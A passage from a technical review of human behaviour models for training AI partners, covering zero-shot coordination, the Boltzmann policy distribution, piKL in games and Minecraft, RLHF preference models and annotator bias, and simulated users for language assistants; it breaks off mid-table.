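More recent methods create variety by changing what the artificial partners have to deal with. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, penalise each partner for going near certain states. The partner's reward becomes

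$$\tilde R = R - \alpha \sum_{\tilde s} \frac{1}{\lVert s' - \tilde s\rVert + \epsilon}$$

where $s'$ is the state the partner reaches, the sum covers the blocked states $\tilde s$, α sets the size of the penalty, and ε prevents division by zero. If the square to the left of a pot is blocked, the partner learns to approach from another side. It still tries to make soup, so its behaviour is unusual but purposeful. The method gradually stops blocking states whose loss would ruin the task, such as the one where a cook picks up a dish.

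In one test, four agents had to spread out to four destinations. There are 24 ways to assign the destinations, so agents that trained separately usually had clashing plans. When the researchers put such agents together, those trained with state blocking averaged 957 points, and those trained with the next-best method averaged 236. When agents played with copies of themselves, every method scored above 940.

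Kang and colleagues then had 40 people play in the five standard kitchens. Their agent had the highest average score in every kitchen. It also had the fewest collisions per delivery, and people rated its teamwork as the smoothest. The researchers had tuned its settings separately for each environment, which may account for some of its lead.

A home robot would also have to work in kitchens it had never trained in. Carroll and colleagues had suggested that training one agent on many layouts might lead it to coordinate in more general ways. Later researchers found that even self-play across many generated kitchens helped agents work with new people. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, found that this was not always enough. In a simple task where two players must meet at the same goal, an agent trained this way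 handled new goal positions well with a familiar partner. When the partners were also new, it scored about half as much as an agent trained with varied partners and goal positions.

Zhang and colleagues also train their agent to predict the next state from the game so far and its own action. The partner's action affects the next state, so the agent has to learn something about its partner to predict well. It learned a rough human model this way, without being given one. A simple classifier could use the agent's internal activity to identify, better than chance, whether an artificial partner was at an early, middle or late stage of training. In one situation, the agent put its onion in the nearest pot when its partner was skilled, but preferred a pot that needed only one more onion when its partner was a beginner, so that at least one soup would get made.

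In a study with 73 people in two kitchens, this agent scored significantly higher than five others, although it had never trained in either kitchen. Players also found it more adaptable and less frustrating. These are good results for training without human data, but neither this study nor the one on state blocking included an agent trained with a simple cloned model of a human. The two studies show which ways of varying artificial partners work best. The comparison by Liang and colleagues remains the more direct evidence on whether human recordings help.

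### Partners with human limits

Giving artificial partners some of the same physical limits as people can also make them more humanlike. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) tests this in a spacecraft-landing game. The partner controls the side thrusters and the AI controls the main engine, so neither can land alone.

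The researchers gave their artificial partners delays based on research on human reactions, typically 80–110 milliseconds to process what they see, 60–80 to press a key, and 120–150 to recover before the next action. The partners also miss small changes in speed and tilt. Each one learns to maximise the game's score within its own limits. Like other reward-based models, these partners need no recordings of the task, and the limits add errors with a physical cause.

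To check how closely the artificial players resembled people, Simmons and colleagues had 20 people play the game alone and compared 22 features of their play. Players with the limits differed from the people by 4.1 on a scale where lower means more alike, and players without them differed by 7.4. Two random halves of the human group typically differed by 1.2. The limited players held the side-thruster keys for about as long as people did, but corrected a tilt in 131 milliseconds on average, compared with 286 for people. Delays of this kind therefore explain only part of how people play.

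Agents trained with these constrained partners did no better or worse with unfamiliar kinds of artificial partners than agents trained by Fictitious Co-Play or population-based training. The constrained partners were the hardest for every agent to work with, and they differed from one another far more than the partners in other pools did. Simmons and colleagues have planned a study in which 100 people will play with each kind of agent. So far, there is evidence that these limits make an artificial player more like a person, but not that training with such players makes an AI a better partner for people.

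## Combining the two kinds of model

A clone reproduces people's habits but predicts badly in states missing from its training data, while a noisily optimal model can make predictions in those states but cannot represent habits. Researchers have tried to combine these advantages with several methods, which differ mainly in how they use human data. The Boltzmann policy distribution needs only the actions of the person it is predicting. An optimal behaviour prior starts with an expert program and corrects it with recordings of people. The piKL method starts with a clone and corrects it by planning.

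### Noise over whole policies

Laidlaw and Dragan keep the exponential formula but apply it to policies instead of routes or single moves. The modelled person picks a policy once and then follows it:

$$P(\pi) \propto \mu(\pi)\, e^{\beta J(\pi)}$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the return the policy can expect, and $\mu(\pi)$ is the weight it has before the reward comes into account. This is the prior. As the person acts, Bayes' rule shifts probability towards the policies that made those actions likely, and the forecast averages over all the policies:

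$$P(\pi \mid h_t) \propto P(\pi) \prod_{i<t} \pi(a_i \mid s_i) \qquad P(a_t \mid h_t, s_t) = \sum_\pi P(\pi \mid h_t)\, \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

To apply this to the commuter, suppose there are only three policies, all with the same μ. Each has a usual route, which it follows 90% of the time, and it takes each of the other two routes 5% of the time. With β at 1 and $J$ counting a single day, the probabilities are:

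| Usual route | Average value of a day | Prior | After one day on A | After four days on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (12 minutes) | −12.05 | 15% | 76% | over 99.9% |
| B (10 minutes) | −10.35 | 84% | 23% | under 0.1% |
| C (15 minutes) | −14.60 | 1% | 0.3% | under 0.1% |
| *Forecast of A for the next day* | | 18% | 70% | 90% |

Ordinary noisy optimality still predicts route B on day five with 88% probability, while the new model predicts route A with 90%. That is the highest probability possible here because every policy includes a 10% chance of deviating each day.

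The result depends on how many days $J$ covers. If it covers ten days instead of one, the gap in value between the A and B policies is ten times larger, and the prior probability of the A policy falls to about 4 in 100 million. Even after four days on route A, the forecast for A is only about 5%. A designer therefore has to choose β with the length of the session in mind.

The designer also has to choose μ. Laidlaw and Dragan draw the action probabilities in each state from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities, with parameter α. When α is small, most policies nearly always take the same action in a given state, while an α of 1 makes every mix of actions equally likely. They tried 0.2 and 1, and 0.2 predicted real players better.

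Under μ alone, a person's action in one state gives no information about their actions in other states. The reward connects these actions, because a policy scores well only if its actions work together. In a small grid where a simulated person carried apples around an obstacle, the model soon learned from the person's moves which way around they would go next time.

### Approximating the distribution

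A real task has far too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan approximate the distribution in three steps:

1. They build a network that takes the state and a list of random numbers, $z$, and outputs action probabilities. Each $z$ produces a different policy. For Overcooked, $z$ has 1,000 numbers.
2. They train the network to produce policies that score well and differ from one another. The objective is to maximise the average of $\beta J(\pi) - d(\pi)$, where $d$ comes from a second network that learns to tell these policies from ones drawn from μ. Its average score estimates the KL divergence between the two groups. Without this term, every $z$ would end up producing the best policy.
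3. They sample 50,000 policies, simulate a session with each, and train a sequence model to predict the next action from the session so far.

The sequence model learns to update its forecasts without calculating the posterior over $z$. Laidlaw and Dragan also tried approximating this posterior directly, but that was slower and predicted people's behaviour less accurately.

If the designer knows the reward function, none of these steps uses recordings of people. Even so, in the three Overcooked kitchens where ordinary noisy optimality had predicted no better than chance, the new model predicted nearly as well as a clone. It reached that level within sessions of about three minutes.

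Most of the recorded actions were "stay", so Laidlaw and Dragan checked how much the reward contributed by training the same kind of sequence model on policies drawn from μ, with no reward. This model seemed to predict about as well as the clone, but mainly because it kept predicting "stay". On the other actions it did badly, while the Boltzmann policy distribution still had a cross-entropy similar to the clone's and slightly lower accuracy.

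The comparison with the clone was slightly uneven because the clone received only the current state, while the new model also received the player's earlier actions. A clone that received those actions too might have predicted better than either. The result matters most to a designer who has no recordings.

Laidlaw and Dragan also trained robots with partners drawn from the distribution and tested them with a human proxy rather than real people. In all three kitchens, these robots outscored those trained with ordinary noisily optimal partners and approached the scores of those trained with a clone. Giving the robots a memory of their partner's actions made little difference, although the ability to learn a person's habits is the model's main advantage. Laidlaw and Dragan suggest that robots with a memory may be harder to train. Another reason may be that the proxy was a clone of many people's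 pooled play, so it probably had weaker habits to adapt to than a single person would.

### Starting from optimal play

A clone usually starts from random weights, so it has to learn from the recordings both how to play and how people play differently from an expert. Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, use the recordings only for the second part:

1. They train an agent by self-play in kitchens drawn at random from about 10 trillion possible layouts.
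2. They copy the agent's weights, $\theta_{\text{SP}}$, into the human model.
3. They adjust the weights in small steps to lower the cross-entropy $L$ on recorded play, and stop when the score on held-out recordings gets worse.

In symbols, with $\eta$ as the size of a step,

$$\theta_0 = \theta_{\text{SP}} \qquad \theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\, \nabla L(\theta_k)$$

Because training stops early, the model tends to stay close to its starting point where the data do little to change it. Its predictions in unfamiliar states therefore lean towards sensible play instead of random actions. In a second version, the researchers adjusted only the last layer of the network and left the rest of the expert agent unchanged.

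The researchers tested the idea with simulated people. A program chose the next subtask, such as fetching an onion, and worked towards it, but paused half the time. They recorded about 32,000 steps of its play in 40 kitchens and tested the fitted models in five others.

The plain clone delivered no soup in any of the five. The models that started from optimal play did deliver soups, and their scores were much closer to the simulated person's. Cross-entropy did not reflect this difference. It was 1.60 for the plain clone, 1.70 for the full version of the new method and 1.61 for the version that adjusted only the last layer. (Uniform guessing among the six actions would score 1.79.) The plain clone's cross-entropy was low mostly because it overestimated how often the person would wait.

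Yang and colleagues showed that 32,000 steps across 40 kitchens were enough to fit a working model from an expert starting point, but not from a random one. Earlier researchers had used about 24,000 steps to model people in one kitchen. Yang and colleagues call the method vastly more data-efficient, but they did not vary the amount of data to measure how much less the method needs.

The simulated person was also a favourable test case because it made no random mistakes apart from its pauses, which made optimal play an unusually good starting point. Preliminary tests with two noisier simulated people gave similar results, but the method still needs to be tested on recordings of real people.

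Robots trained with the improved models scored highest with the simulated person in almost all the kitchens, sometimes by small margins. Robots trained with the plain clone did worse than self-play agents, so a poor enough clone can be a worse human model than the assumption that people play perfectly.

### Planning that stays close to a clone

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, begin with a clone, τ, and improve it by planning. The method, piKL, looks for a policy with a high expected value but subtracts a penalty for departing from the clone:

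$$\max_\pi \; \sum_a \pi(a)\, Q(a) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \tau)$$

The weight λ sets the size of the penalty. Writing out the KL divergence turns this expression into

$$-\lambda \sum_a \pi(a) \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda}}$$

which is highest when π is proportional to the denominator:

$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

This is noisy optimality with β equal to 1/λ, except that each action is also weighted by the clone's probability for it. If the clone gives every action the same probability, this becomes the ordinary formula. A very large λ gives the clone's behaviour, and a λ near zero gives the best action.

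Suppose a clone fitted to many commuters gives route A 70%, route B 25% and route C 5%. The table shows what planning does to these figures:

| | Route A | Route B | Route C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone alone | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| λ = 10 | 67% | 29% | 4% |
| λ = 2 | 50% | 49% | 1% |
| λ = 0.5 | 5% | 95% | 0% |

Like β, λ depends on the units of the reward.

Planning mainly removes mistakes that lose many points. Suppose a cloned cook has a 2% chance of walking into a dead end, which loses 10 points, and a 2% chance of pausing, which loses half a point. With λ at 2, planning reduces the first chance to about 0.01% and the second only to 1.6%. If the clone was wrong about the dead end, this correction stops one bad step from leading to many others. But the formula reduces the person's real mistakes as well as the clone's errors. If 70% of commuters really do take route A, the model with λ at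 2 is less accurate than the clone it started from.

### Results in chess and Go

In chess and Go, the planning program is Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out sequences of moves and spends more time on moves that have gone well or to which the clone assigns high probability. The constant $c_{\text{PUCT}}$ plays the same role as λ, in that a higher value keeps the result closer to the clone.

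Jacob and colleagues used existing chess clones, each fitted to about 10 million online games by players in one skill band. They fitted their own Go clone to about 73,000 professional games. The table gives the share of human moves that each model predicted correctly.

| Players | Clone alone | With planning, best setting | With planning, weakest pull towards the clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.4% |
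| Chess, rated about 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

The improvement is small, and for the weakest players it is hardly larger than the margin of error. It grows with the players' skill, which makes sense if better players look further ahead. Playing strength increased much more, and the models with planning won more than 85% of their games against the clones. The clone of 1900-rated players plays well below their level, so planning can bring a model closer to the people it represents in both its moves and its results. The researchers did not test the models against people.

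### Diplomacy, Hanabi and driving

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players move at the same time and must cooperate with rivals to do well. Researchers used a version in which players cannot talk. With λ at 0.1, piKL predicted people's orders about as well as a clone did and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ at 0.001, it predicted people's orders better than planning without a penalty did and scored slightly higher. A policy that ignores how people play can lose points in this game because it needs their cooperation.

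*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) draws λ at random for each simulated player, since some people plan more carefully than others. Its agent, Diplodocus, plans against this mixture of players but uses a low λ for its own moves, so it plays closer to a best response than to its human model.

Two versions of Diplodocus and two other agents played in a tournament with 62 people. Each of the 200 games had one agent and six people, who did not know which player was the agent. The ranks below cover the 43 participants who played at least five games.

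| Agent | Average score | Rank by rating |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus, trained with a stronger pull towards the clone | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus, trained with a weaker pull | 26% | 3 |
| Best response to a clone | 23% | 6 |
| Self-play without human data | 13% | 32 |

If all seven players were equally good, each would average 14%, so the self-play agent was no better than an average participant, although self-play agents of this kind do well with copies of themselves. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the tournament does not clearly separate Diplodocus from the best response to a clone, because the standard errors are about four percentage points. The difference was clear in games among artificial agents, where Diplodocus scored 28–29% and the best response to a clone scored 18%.

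The card game Hanabi is closer to the shared kitchen because both players receive the same score, up to 25. Each player sees their partner's cards but not their own, so they rely on a limited number of hints. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) fitted a clone to about 240,000 online games. They used piKL with a range of λ values to simulate players from average to exceptional, and fitted a new model to the simulated games. They then trained a best response to this model, with a small penalty for departing from human play, and let it plan ahead during games.

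In the first study, 56 people with varied experience played one game with each of three partners. They averaged 14.5 points with a human expert, 16.7 with an ordinary best response to a clone and 17.2 with the new agent. Each average has a standard error of more than one point, so the study doesn't show which AI was the better partner. In the second study, experts played over 200 games with the two agents. They averaged 22.2 points and had perfect scores in 32% of games with the new agent, compared with 21.2 points (p = 0.097) and 23% of games (p = 0.058) with the ordinary best response.

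These results favour the new agent but aren't conclusive. Hu and colleagues changed the human model, how the agent was trained and how it played all at once, so we can't tell from the studies how much the better human model contributed. Simulating the games also took a lot of computation, occupying 500 graphics processors for 42 hours.

Human driving data can show which convention people follow when planning gives no reason to prefer one. Two cars avoid a collision equally well if both keep left or both keep right. When two actions have the same value, the piKL formula keeps their relative probabilities the same as in the clone, so the model follows the convention in the recordings. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) apply a similar idea in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*. Their simulated drivers learn by driving with one another,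 and human driving data keep the resulting policy close to the way people drive.

### Eight human models in Minecraft

Laidlaw and colleagues made the most direct comparison of the two approaches and their combination, using eight models of people building houses in Minecraft. Two models were reward-based. One used ordinary reinforcement learning with a bonus for varied actions, and the other used AlphaZero, which combines reinforcement learning with tree search. Three were clones, one fitted to nine episodes of people building alone, one to nine episodes of people building with a human assistant, and one to all 18. The last three models each applied piKL to a different clone.

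The cross-entropies in the table come from recordings of people building alone and of people building with an assistant. The last three columns show how much of a house each model had completed when it built alone.

| Human model | Cross-entropy, alone | Cross-entropy, with assistant | After 5 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 12.23 | 12.24 | 96% | 99% | 100% |
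| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Clone, alone | 2.11 | 2.15 | 13% | 30% | 58% |
| Clone, with assistant | 2.13 | 2.06 | 18% | 40% | 71% |
| Clone, all episodes | 1.89 | 1.99 | 17% | 41% | 71% |
| piKL, alone | 2.18 | 2.37 | 40% | 66% | 82% |
| piKL, with assistant | 2.25 | 2.29 | 42% | 74% | 92% |
| piKL, all episodes | 1.98 | 2.20 | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | | | 42% | 80% | 95% |

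The reward-based models had almost finished after five minutes, when people were less than halfway. These models also predicted people's actions very poorly. The game has over 20,000 possible actions, and giving them all equal probability would score about 9.9. The model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning scored worse than that because it gave almost no probability to many of the actions people took.

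The clones predicted single actions best but built too slowly, probably because their errors compounded. Applying piKL to the clone fitted to all 18 episodes corrected most of this slowness and made its predictions only slightly worse. A cross-entropy of 1.89 means that the model typically gave a person's action a probability of about 15%, and 1.98 means about 14%.

The close match in building speed is partly due to tuning. Laidlaw and colleagues tried three values of $c_{\text{PUCT}}$. At 10, the model had built 60% of the house after five minutes. At 50, it had built only 36%, but its cross-entropy fell to 1.91. They chose 30, which gave 44% of the house and a cross-entropy of 1.98, because it matched people's speed and still predicted well. The experiment shows that one setting can do reasonably well on both measures, but not that piKL would match people's speed in a new task without data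 to tune it.

Tree search gives zero probability to any action it never tries, so if a person takes such an action even once, the model's cross-entropy is infinite. Laidlaw and colleagues replaced the search's probabilities with a formula that gives every action a nonzero probability.

The clones needed a memory to predict well. Without one, the best clone's cross-entropy rose from 1.89 to 2.13, and without the person's previous action as an input it rose to 2.40. But both weaker predictors built slightly more of the house in the first five minutes, 21% and 22% compared with 17%. Similarly, the cloned drivers predicted better but drove worse when they had a record of their recent path.

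### Which model trained the best assistants

Laidlaw and colleagues trained eight assistants, each with a different human model. The assistants could not see the plan of the house, so each one's network learned to predict both the plan and the person's next action. A tree search used these predictions to choose the assistant's actions. They then tested every assistant with all eight human models.

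The assistants trained with piKL models generally did best, letting the simulated builders complete more of the house with fewer actions of their own. Those trained with the two reward-based models did worst. This is good evidence against using plain noisy optimality here, but weaker evidence that piKL is better than cloning, because three of the eight test partners were piKL models and three more were the cloned models they contain.

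For further tests, the researchers chose the assistant trained with the piKL human model based on all 18 episodes. Paired with that model, the assistant built about 26% of the house and reduced the simulated person's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human assistant built about 3% and saved only four actions.

In a study, sixteen people then built the same house five times each, once for practice and once in each of four conditions: alone, with the imitating assistant, with the new assistant and with a human expert. The researchers varied the order of the conditions so that practice would not favour any of them. On a five-point scale, participants rated the helpfulness of the imitating assistant at 1.7, the new assistant at 3.1 and the human expert at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than alone. Several were impressed that the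 new assistant learned from corrections.

The study shows that an assistant trained with a piKL model can help real people. This assistant did better than the imitating assistant, but the human model may not be the reason, because the two were also trained by entirely different methods. Comparing human models would require people to play with assistants that differ only in the human model used to train them.

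### What the combined models still assume

All three methods need a reward function. Laidlaw and colleagues knew which house each person was building, and the other researchers used the score of a game. If someone in a kitchen wants tomato soup although onion soup scores better, planning treats choosing tomatoes as a mistake and gives that choice a lower probability. A model that starts from optimal play has the same bias in situations where there are few recordings of people.

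A designer who doesn't know the reward can use these models to infer it from behaviour, and noise over whole policies should make the inference more cautious. Suppose the commuter is equally likely at first to want the shortest walk or to like route A. If the commuter likes A, it is worth −10 a day and B is worth −12. After four days on route A, the probability that the commuter likes it is 99.97% under ordinary noisy optimality but 85% under the three-policy model, because there four repetitions of one habit count as little more than a single choice. Laidlaw and Dragan also expect their model to improve goal inference, because it predicts people's behaviour better, but they left testing this to future work.

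The methods differ greatly in how much human data they need. The Boltzmann policy distribution needs no recorded human data, but it must observe the current person to learn their habits. For piKL, 18 episodes were enough in Minecraft, while the Hanabi clone used 240,000 games. The quality of the clone matters because planning cannot restore a human action that the clone gives zero probability.

The methods also assume that people are fairly close to optimal, an assumption that is weakest for beginners. In chess, planning improved predictions by 1.1 percentage points for players rated about 1900, but by only 0.2 for those rated about 1100. The Boltzmann policy distribution can learn a habit that lowers a person's reward, but learning it takes more evidence the more reward the habit loses over a session.

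The Boltzmann policy distribution also assumes that a person keeps the same policy throughout. Suppose the commuter discovers route B on the fifth day and takes it from then on. After three days on B, the three-policy model still gives route A a probability of 70%, because four days on A outweigh three on B. Its forecast switches to B only after a fourth day on B.

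## Simulated users and preference models for language assistants

Developers of language assistants use models of human behaviour at two stages of training. A preference model represents the people who compare an assistant's answers, and its standard form assumes noisy optimality. A simulated user writes the human side of practice conversations, and developers build it either by imitation, using recorded conversations, or by instructing an existing language model to act like a user.

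### From comparisons to a reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators read two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A network called the reward model learns to give preferred answers higher scores. Reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to produce answers that score well.

The link between scores and choices is the exponential formula with only two options. If answers A and B have rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, then

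$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \frac{e^{\beta r_A}}{e^{\beta r_A} + e^{\beta r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The second step divides the top and bottom by $e^{\beta r_A}$. The result is the logistic function of the difference in reward, $\sigma(\beta(r_A - r_B))$, also known as the Bradley–Terry model. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every answer's score doesn't change the result.

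Suppose the reward model currently scores A at 0.5 and B at 1.5, β is 1, and an annotator prefers A. The model gave that choice a probability of 27%, for a cross-entropy of 1.31. Training raises A's score and lowers B's, each in proportion to β times the probability that the model had given to the other choice, here 0.73. With a step size of 0.5, the scores become 0.87 and 1.13, and the predicted probability of the annotator's choice rises to 43%. (In practice, training changes the network's weights, so the scores of similar answers move too.)

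### How a shared bias enters the reward

If annotators sometimes click the wrong answer at random, the fitted scores move closer together, but the better answer still scores higher. A bias that annotators share has a different effect. Suppose they judge quality well but also favour long answers, adding a bonus $b$ for every hundred words. With $L$ as the length in hundreds of words, they prefer A with probability

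$$\sigma\big(\beta[(r_A + bL_A) - (r_B + bL_B)]\big)$$

A reward model that scores every answer at $r + bL$ fits these choices perfectly. The comparisons cannot show which part of the score is bias, and collecting more of them only makes the estimate of $b$ more precise.

Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because it maximises the score. If three annotators in four pick the biased answer, that answer scores ln 3, or about 1.10 points, higher than the alternative when β is 1. An assistant that maximises the score will then give the biased answer nearly every time, rather than three times in four.

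Horter and colleagues saw this in their experiments on cognitive biases, including the conjunction fallacy. People who read a description of Linda, a politically active woman, tend to think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, even though that is impossible. With β fixed, the researchers' model almost never answered correctly once the biased answer won three quarters of the training comparisons.

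### A different β for each comparison

Horter and colleagues' remedy is to lower β when a second language model suspects that a bias influenced the annotator's choice. A short calculation shows when this can work. Suppose a question has one vote for the correct answer, with rationality coefficient $\beta_c$, and $n$ votes for the biased answer, each with $\beta_b$. If $d$ is the correct answer's lead in score, the reward model minimises

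$$-\log \sigma(\beta_c d) - n \log \sigma(-\beta_b d)$$

At $d = 0$ the slope of this curve is $(n\beta_b - \beta_c)/2$. The curve has a single minimum, so the correct answer scores higher only if $\beta_c$ is more than $n$ times $\beta_b$. This is impossible if β is the same for every vote and the biased answer has more votes. With three votes for the biased answer and one for the correct answer, setting $\beta_c = 0.9$ and $\beta_b = 0.1$ puts the correct answer about 1.7 points ahead.

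The condition becomes harder to meet as the share of biased votes rises, which fits the results. Before any of this training, the model answered 42.4% of the test questions correctly.

| Biased share of training comparisons | Correct answers, β fixed at 1 | Correct answers, β set for each comparison |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Three quarters | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| Five sixths | 1.8% | 53.5% |

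The method also raised the accuracy of a second model, Qwen3-8B, from 45.8% to 60.0%. It judges the answer that the annotator chose, rather than the question, so an annotator who avoids a trap keeps a high β. Some of the learning carried over to new questions. A model trained on a separate set of 205 questions about eight biases then answered 44.3% of the larger dataset's questions about anchoring correctly, up from 37.7%. (Anchoring means sticking too closely to a first impression.)

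For some biases, the bias detector consistently picked the wrong answer as the biased one, so the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find these cases and reverse its scores. A developer who wanted to do the same would have to know which bias each question might trigger. Horter and colleagues also conclude that the method tolerates a noisy detector, but they tested this by recalculating β with noisier scores, without training new models.

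They acknowledge that letting a language model discount people's stated preferences risks being paternalistic. Their questions had correct answers, so they could tell a bias from a preference. That is harder when an annotator favours long answers, because the annotator may simply like them.

### Acting like a user or imitating one

A simulated user is a model that assigns a probability to each message a person might send next, based on the conversation so far and usually a description of what the person wants. Fine-tuning a language model on the human side of real conversations is behaviour cloning, with words as the actions. Prompting a model to play the user is easier, because a developer only has to write instructions such as "you are a user who wants help with a blog post" and doesn't need recorded conversations.

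A role-playing language model is not a noisily optimal agent. It has no explicit reward function for the user's goal, does not calculate the value of each possible message, and has no β. Its temperature setting controls the randomness of each word, but there is no reason for this randomness to make serious mistakes rarer than minor ones, as the exponential formula does.

In both cases, the developer provides a goal and relies on an assumption about how people pursue it. Both kinds of model also tend to err by being more orderly and competent than real people.

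How developers make assistants may explain part of this tendency. Before RLHF, a language model is roughly a clone of human writing. RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving away from that clone. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, note that the ideal result of such training is

$$\pi(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\lambda}$$

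where $\pi_0$ is the original model, $x$ is a piece of text and λ sets the size of the penalty. This is the piKL formula, but here $r$ measures what annotators like in an assistant's answers, which has little to do with what a simulated user wants. An assistant told to play a user is therefore a clone of human writing, shifted towards behaviour that annotators approve of.

Shapira and colleagues compared 120 pairs of models before and after this kind of training. Each model predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in games of bargaining, persuasion and negotiation, and in repeated games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. The original model predicted people better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. Asking the models to predict what a human would do, or to take on a selfish or emotional persona, did not eliminate this difference.

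The trained models did better when there was no history to respond to. They won 57 of 71 comparisons on games played only once and 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries. In bargaining, negotiation and persuasion, they won more comparisons in the first round but fell behind from the second. Shapira and colleagues attribute this to people retaliating, returning favours and bluffing as a game goes on, which annotators do not reward. If they are right, role-play should be least realistic in long conversations, where earlier replies may have annoyed the user.

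### Whether language models expect people to be rational

In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked models from 2024 to predict people's choices between gambles, such as $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. They used 9,831 problems for which they knew how many people had chosen each option.

When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with always choosing the gamble with the higher expected value. People's choices correlated at only 0.48 with that rule, and at 0.61 with GPT-4o's predictions. The other models showed the same tendency, which was generally stronger in more capable ones. Without step-by-step reasoning, the predictions were noisier, and GPT-4 Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices instead, its answers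 came closer to what people do.

Reasoning improved the correlation with people's choices for all four models tested with and without it, but increased the average squared error for three of them. When the models reasoned, they gave almost the same answer to a problem every time, in effect predicting that everyone would choose alike, although people were often divided. A noisy-optimality model with β set too high also predicts too little variation in people's choices.

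The researchers also had models infer preferences from choices. The models compared 47 choices between groups of sweets, or of electric shocks, and judged which showed the stronger preference for a particular item. For sweets, GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's ranking. Both rankings were close to what Bayes' rule gives under noisy optimality. People, like the models, therefore interpret others as more rational than they are. A developer who checks a simulated user by reading its messages may therefore find overly rational behaviour convincing.

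Several studies of newer models have similar findings, but most measure the models' own choices rather than their predictions of people's choices. Liu and colleagues found similar results for both. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) fitted β to models' choices between gambles and found that it rose with each generation from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1. People's β was similar to that of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), five of nine models, including GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3 Flash, took a gamble at least 94% of the time when it had the higher expected value and at most 10% when it had the lower. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that models that reason before answering maximise expected gains unless told otherwise.

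Results are more mixed outside gambles with stated odds. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) used models in place of people in business experiments and found that the models' decisions were, on average, closer to optimal. But in a forecasting task, the models reacted less than people did to new data, which made their forecasts better than people's when conditions were stable and worse when conditions were changing. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models gave more humanlike answers in tasks about preferences, but often gave rational answers in tasks about beliefs.

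Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, asked 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, to choose between a standard product and a premium one. Presenting the purchase as a pleasure instead of a practical matter more than doubled how often the average model chose the premium product. Theory predicts a shift in the same direction for people, because they should care more about quality and less about price when buying for pleasure. Only 26% of the combinations of model and wording that the researchers could test showed both more weight on quality and less on price. Larger models and step-by-step reasoning did not reliably reduce the effect of the wording. A role-playing model can therefore depart from rational choice in the same direction as people but for different reasons, and may then respond differently from people when prices change.

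### Assistants that differ only in their simulated user

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, by Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), gives the most direct evidence on which kind of simulated user to train with. They trained copies of one small assistant, with 3 billion parameters, and changed only the simulated user each copy trained with.

All the main simulated users started from the same 14-billion-parameter language model. Fine-tuning one on about 269,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, lowered its cross-entropy on users' words from 2.01 to 1.44. The others role-played users. The simplest was given a goal and told to be vague, make occasional mistakes and put in little effort. Another began each conversation with a real user's opening message. The most elaborate also took on a random persona,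 such as an impatient user or one who makes many typing errors.

In each practice conversation, the simulated user knew the goal and the assistant had to work it out. After at most five exchanges, two other language models, which could see the goal, scored the assistant's helpfulness. Reinforcement learning then trained each assistant over roughly 100,000 conversations, using these scores as the reward.

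The researchers then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. On each of at least five turns, each person saw replies from two unnamed assistants side by side and chose the better one. The conversation continued from the chosen reply.

| Comparison | Share of choices won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with simplest role-player, against untrained | 51% | 47–55% |
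| Trained with fine-tuned user, against untrained | 58% | 54–62% |
| Trained with fine-tuned user, against trained with simplest role-player | 57% | 53–61% |

Training with the role-player produced no improvement people could detect. Participants often described the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user as more personal and aware of the context, though some found it long-winded when they wanted something short. They often found the assistant trained with the role-player thorough but stiff, with too many bullet points.

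The study with people did not include the more elaborate role-players. Suh and colleagues compared those on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations. An assistant writes the next reply in each conversation, and language models check it against a list of requirements. Model sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Simulated user in training | Size | Wins against untrained assistant | Requirements met |
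|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 51.1% |
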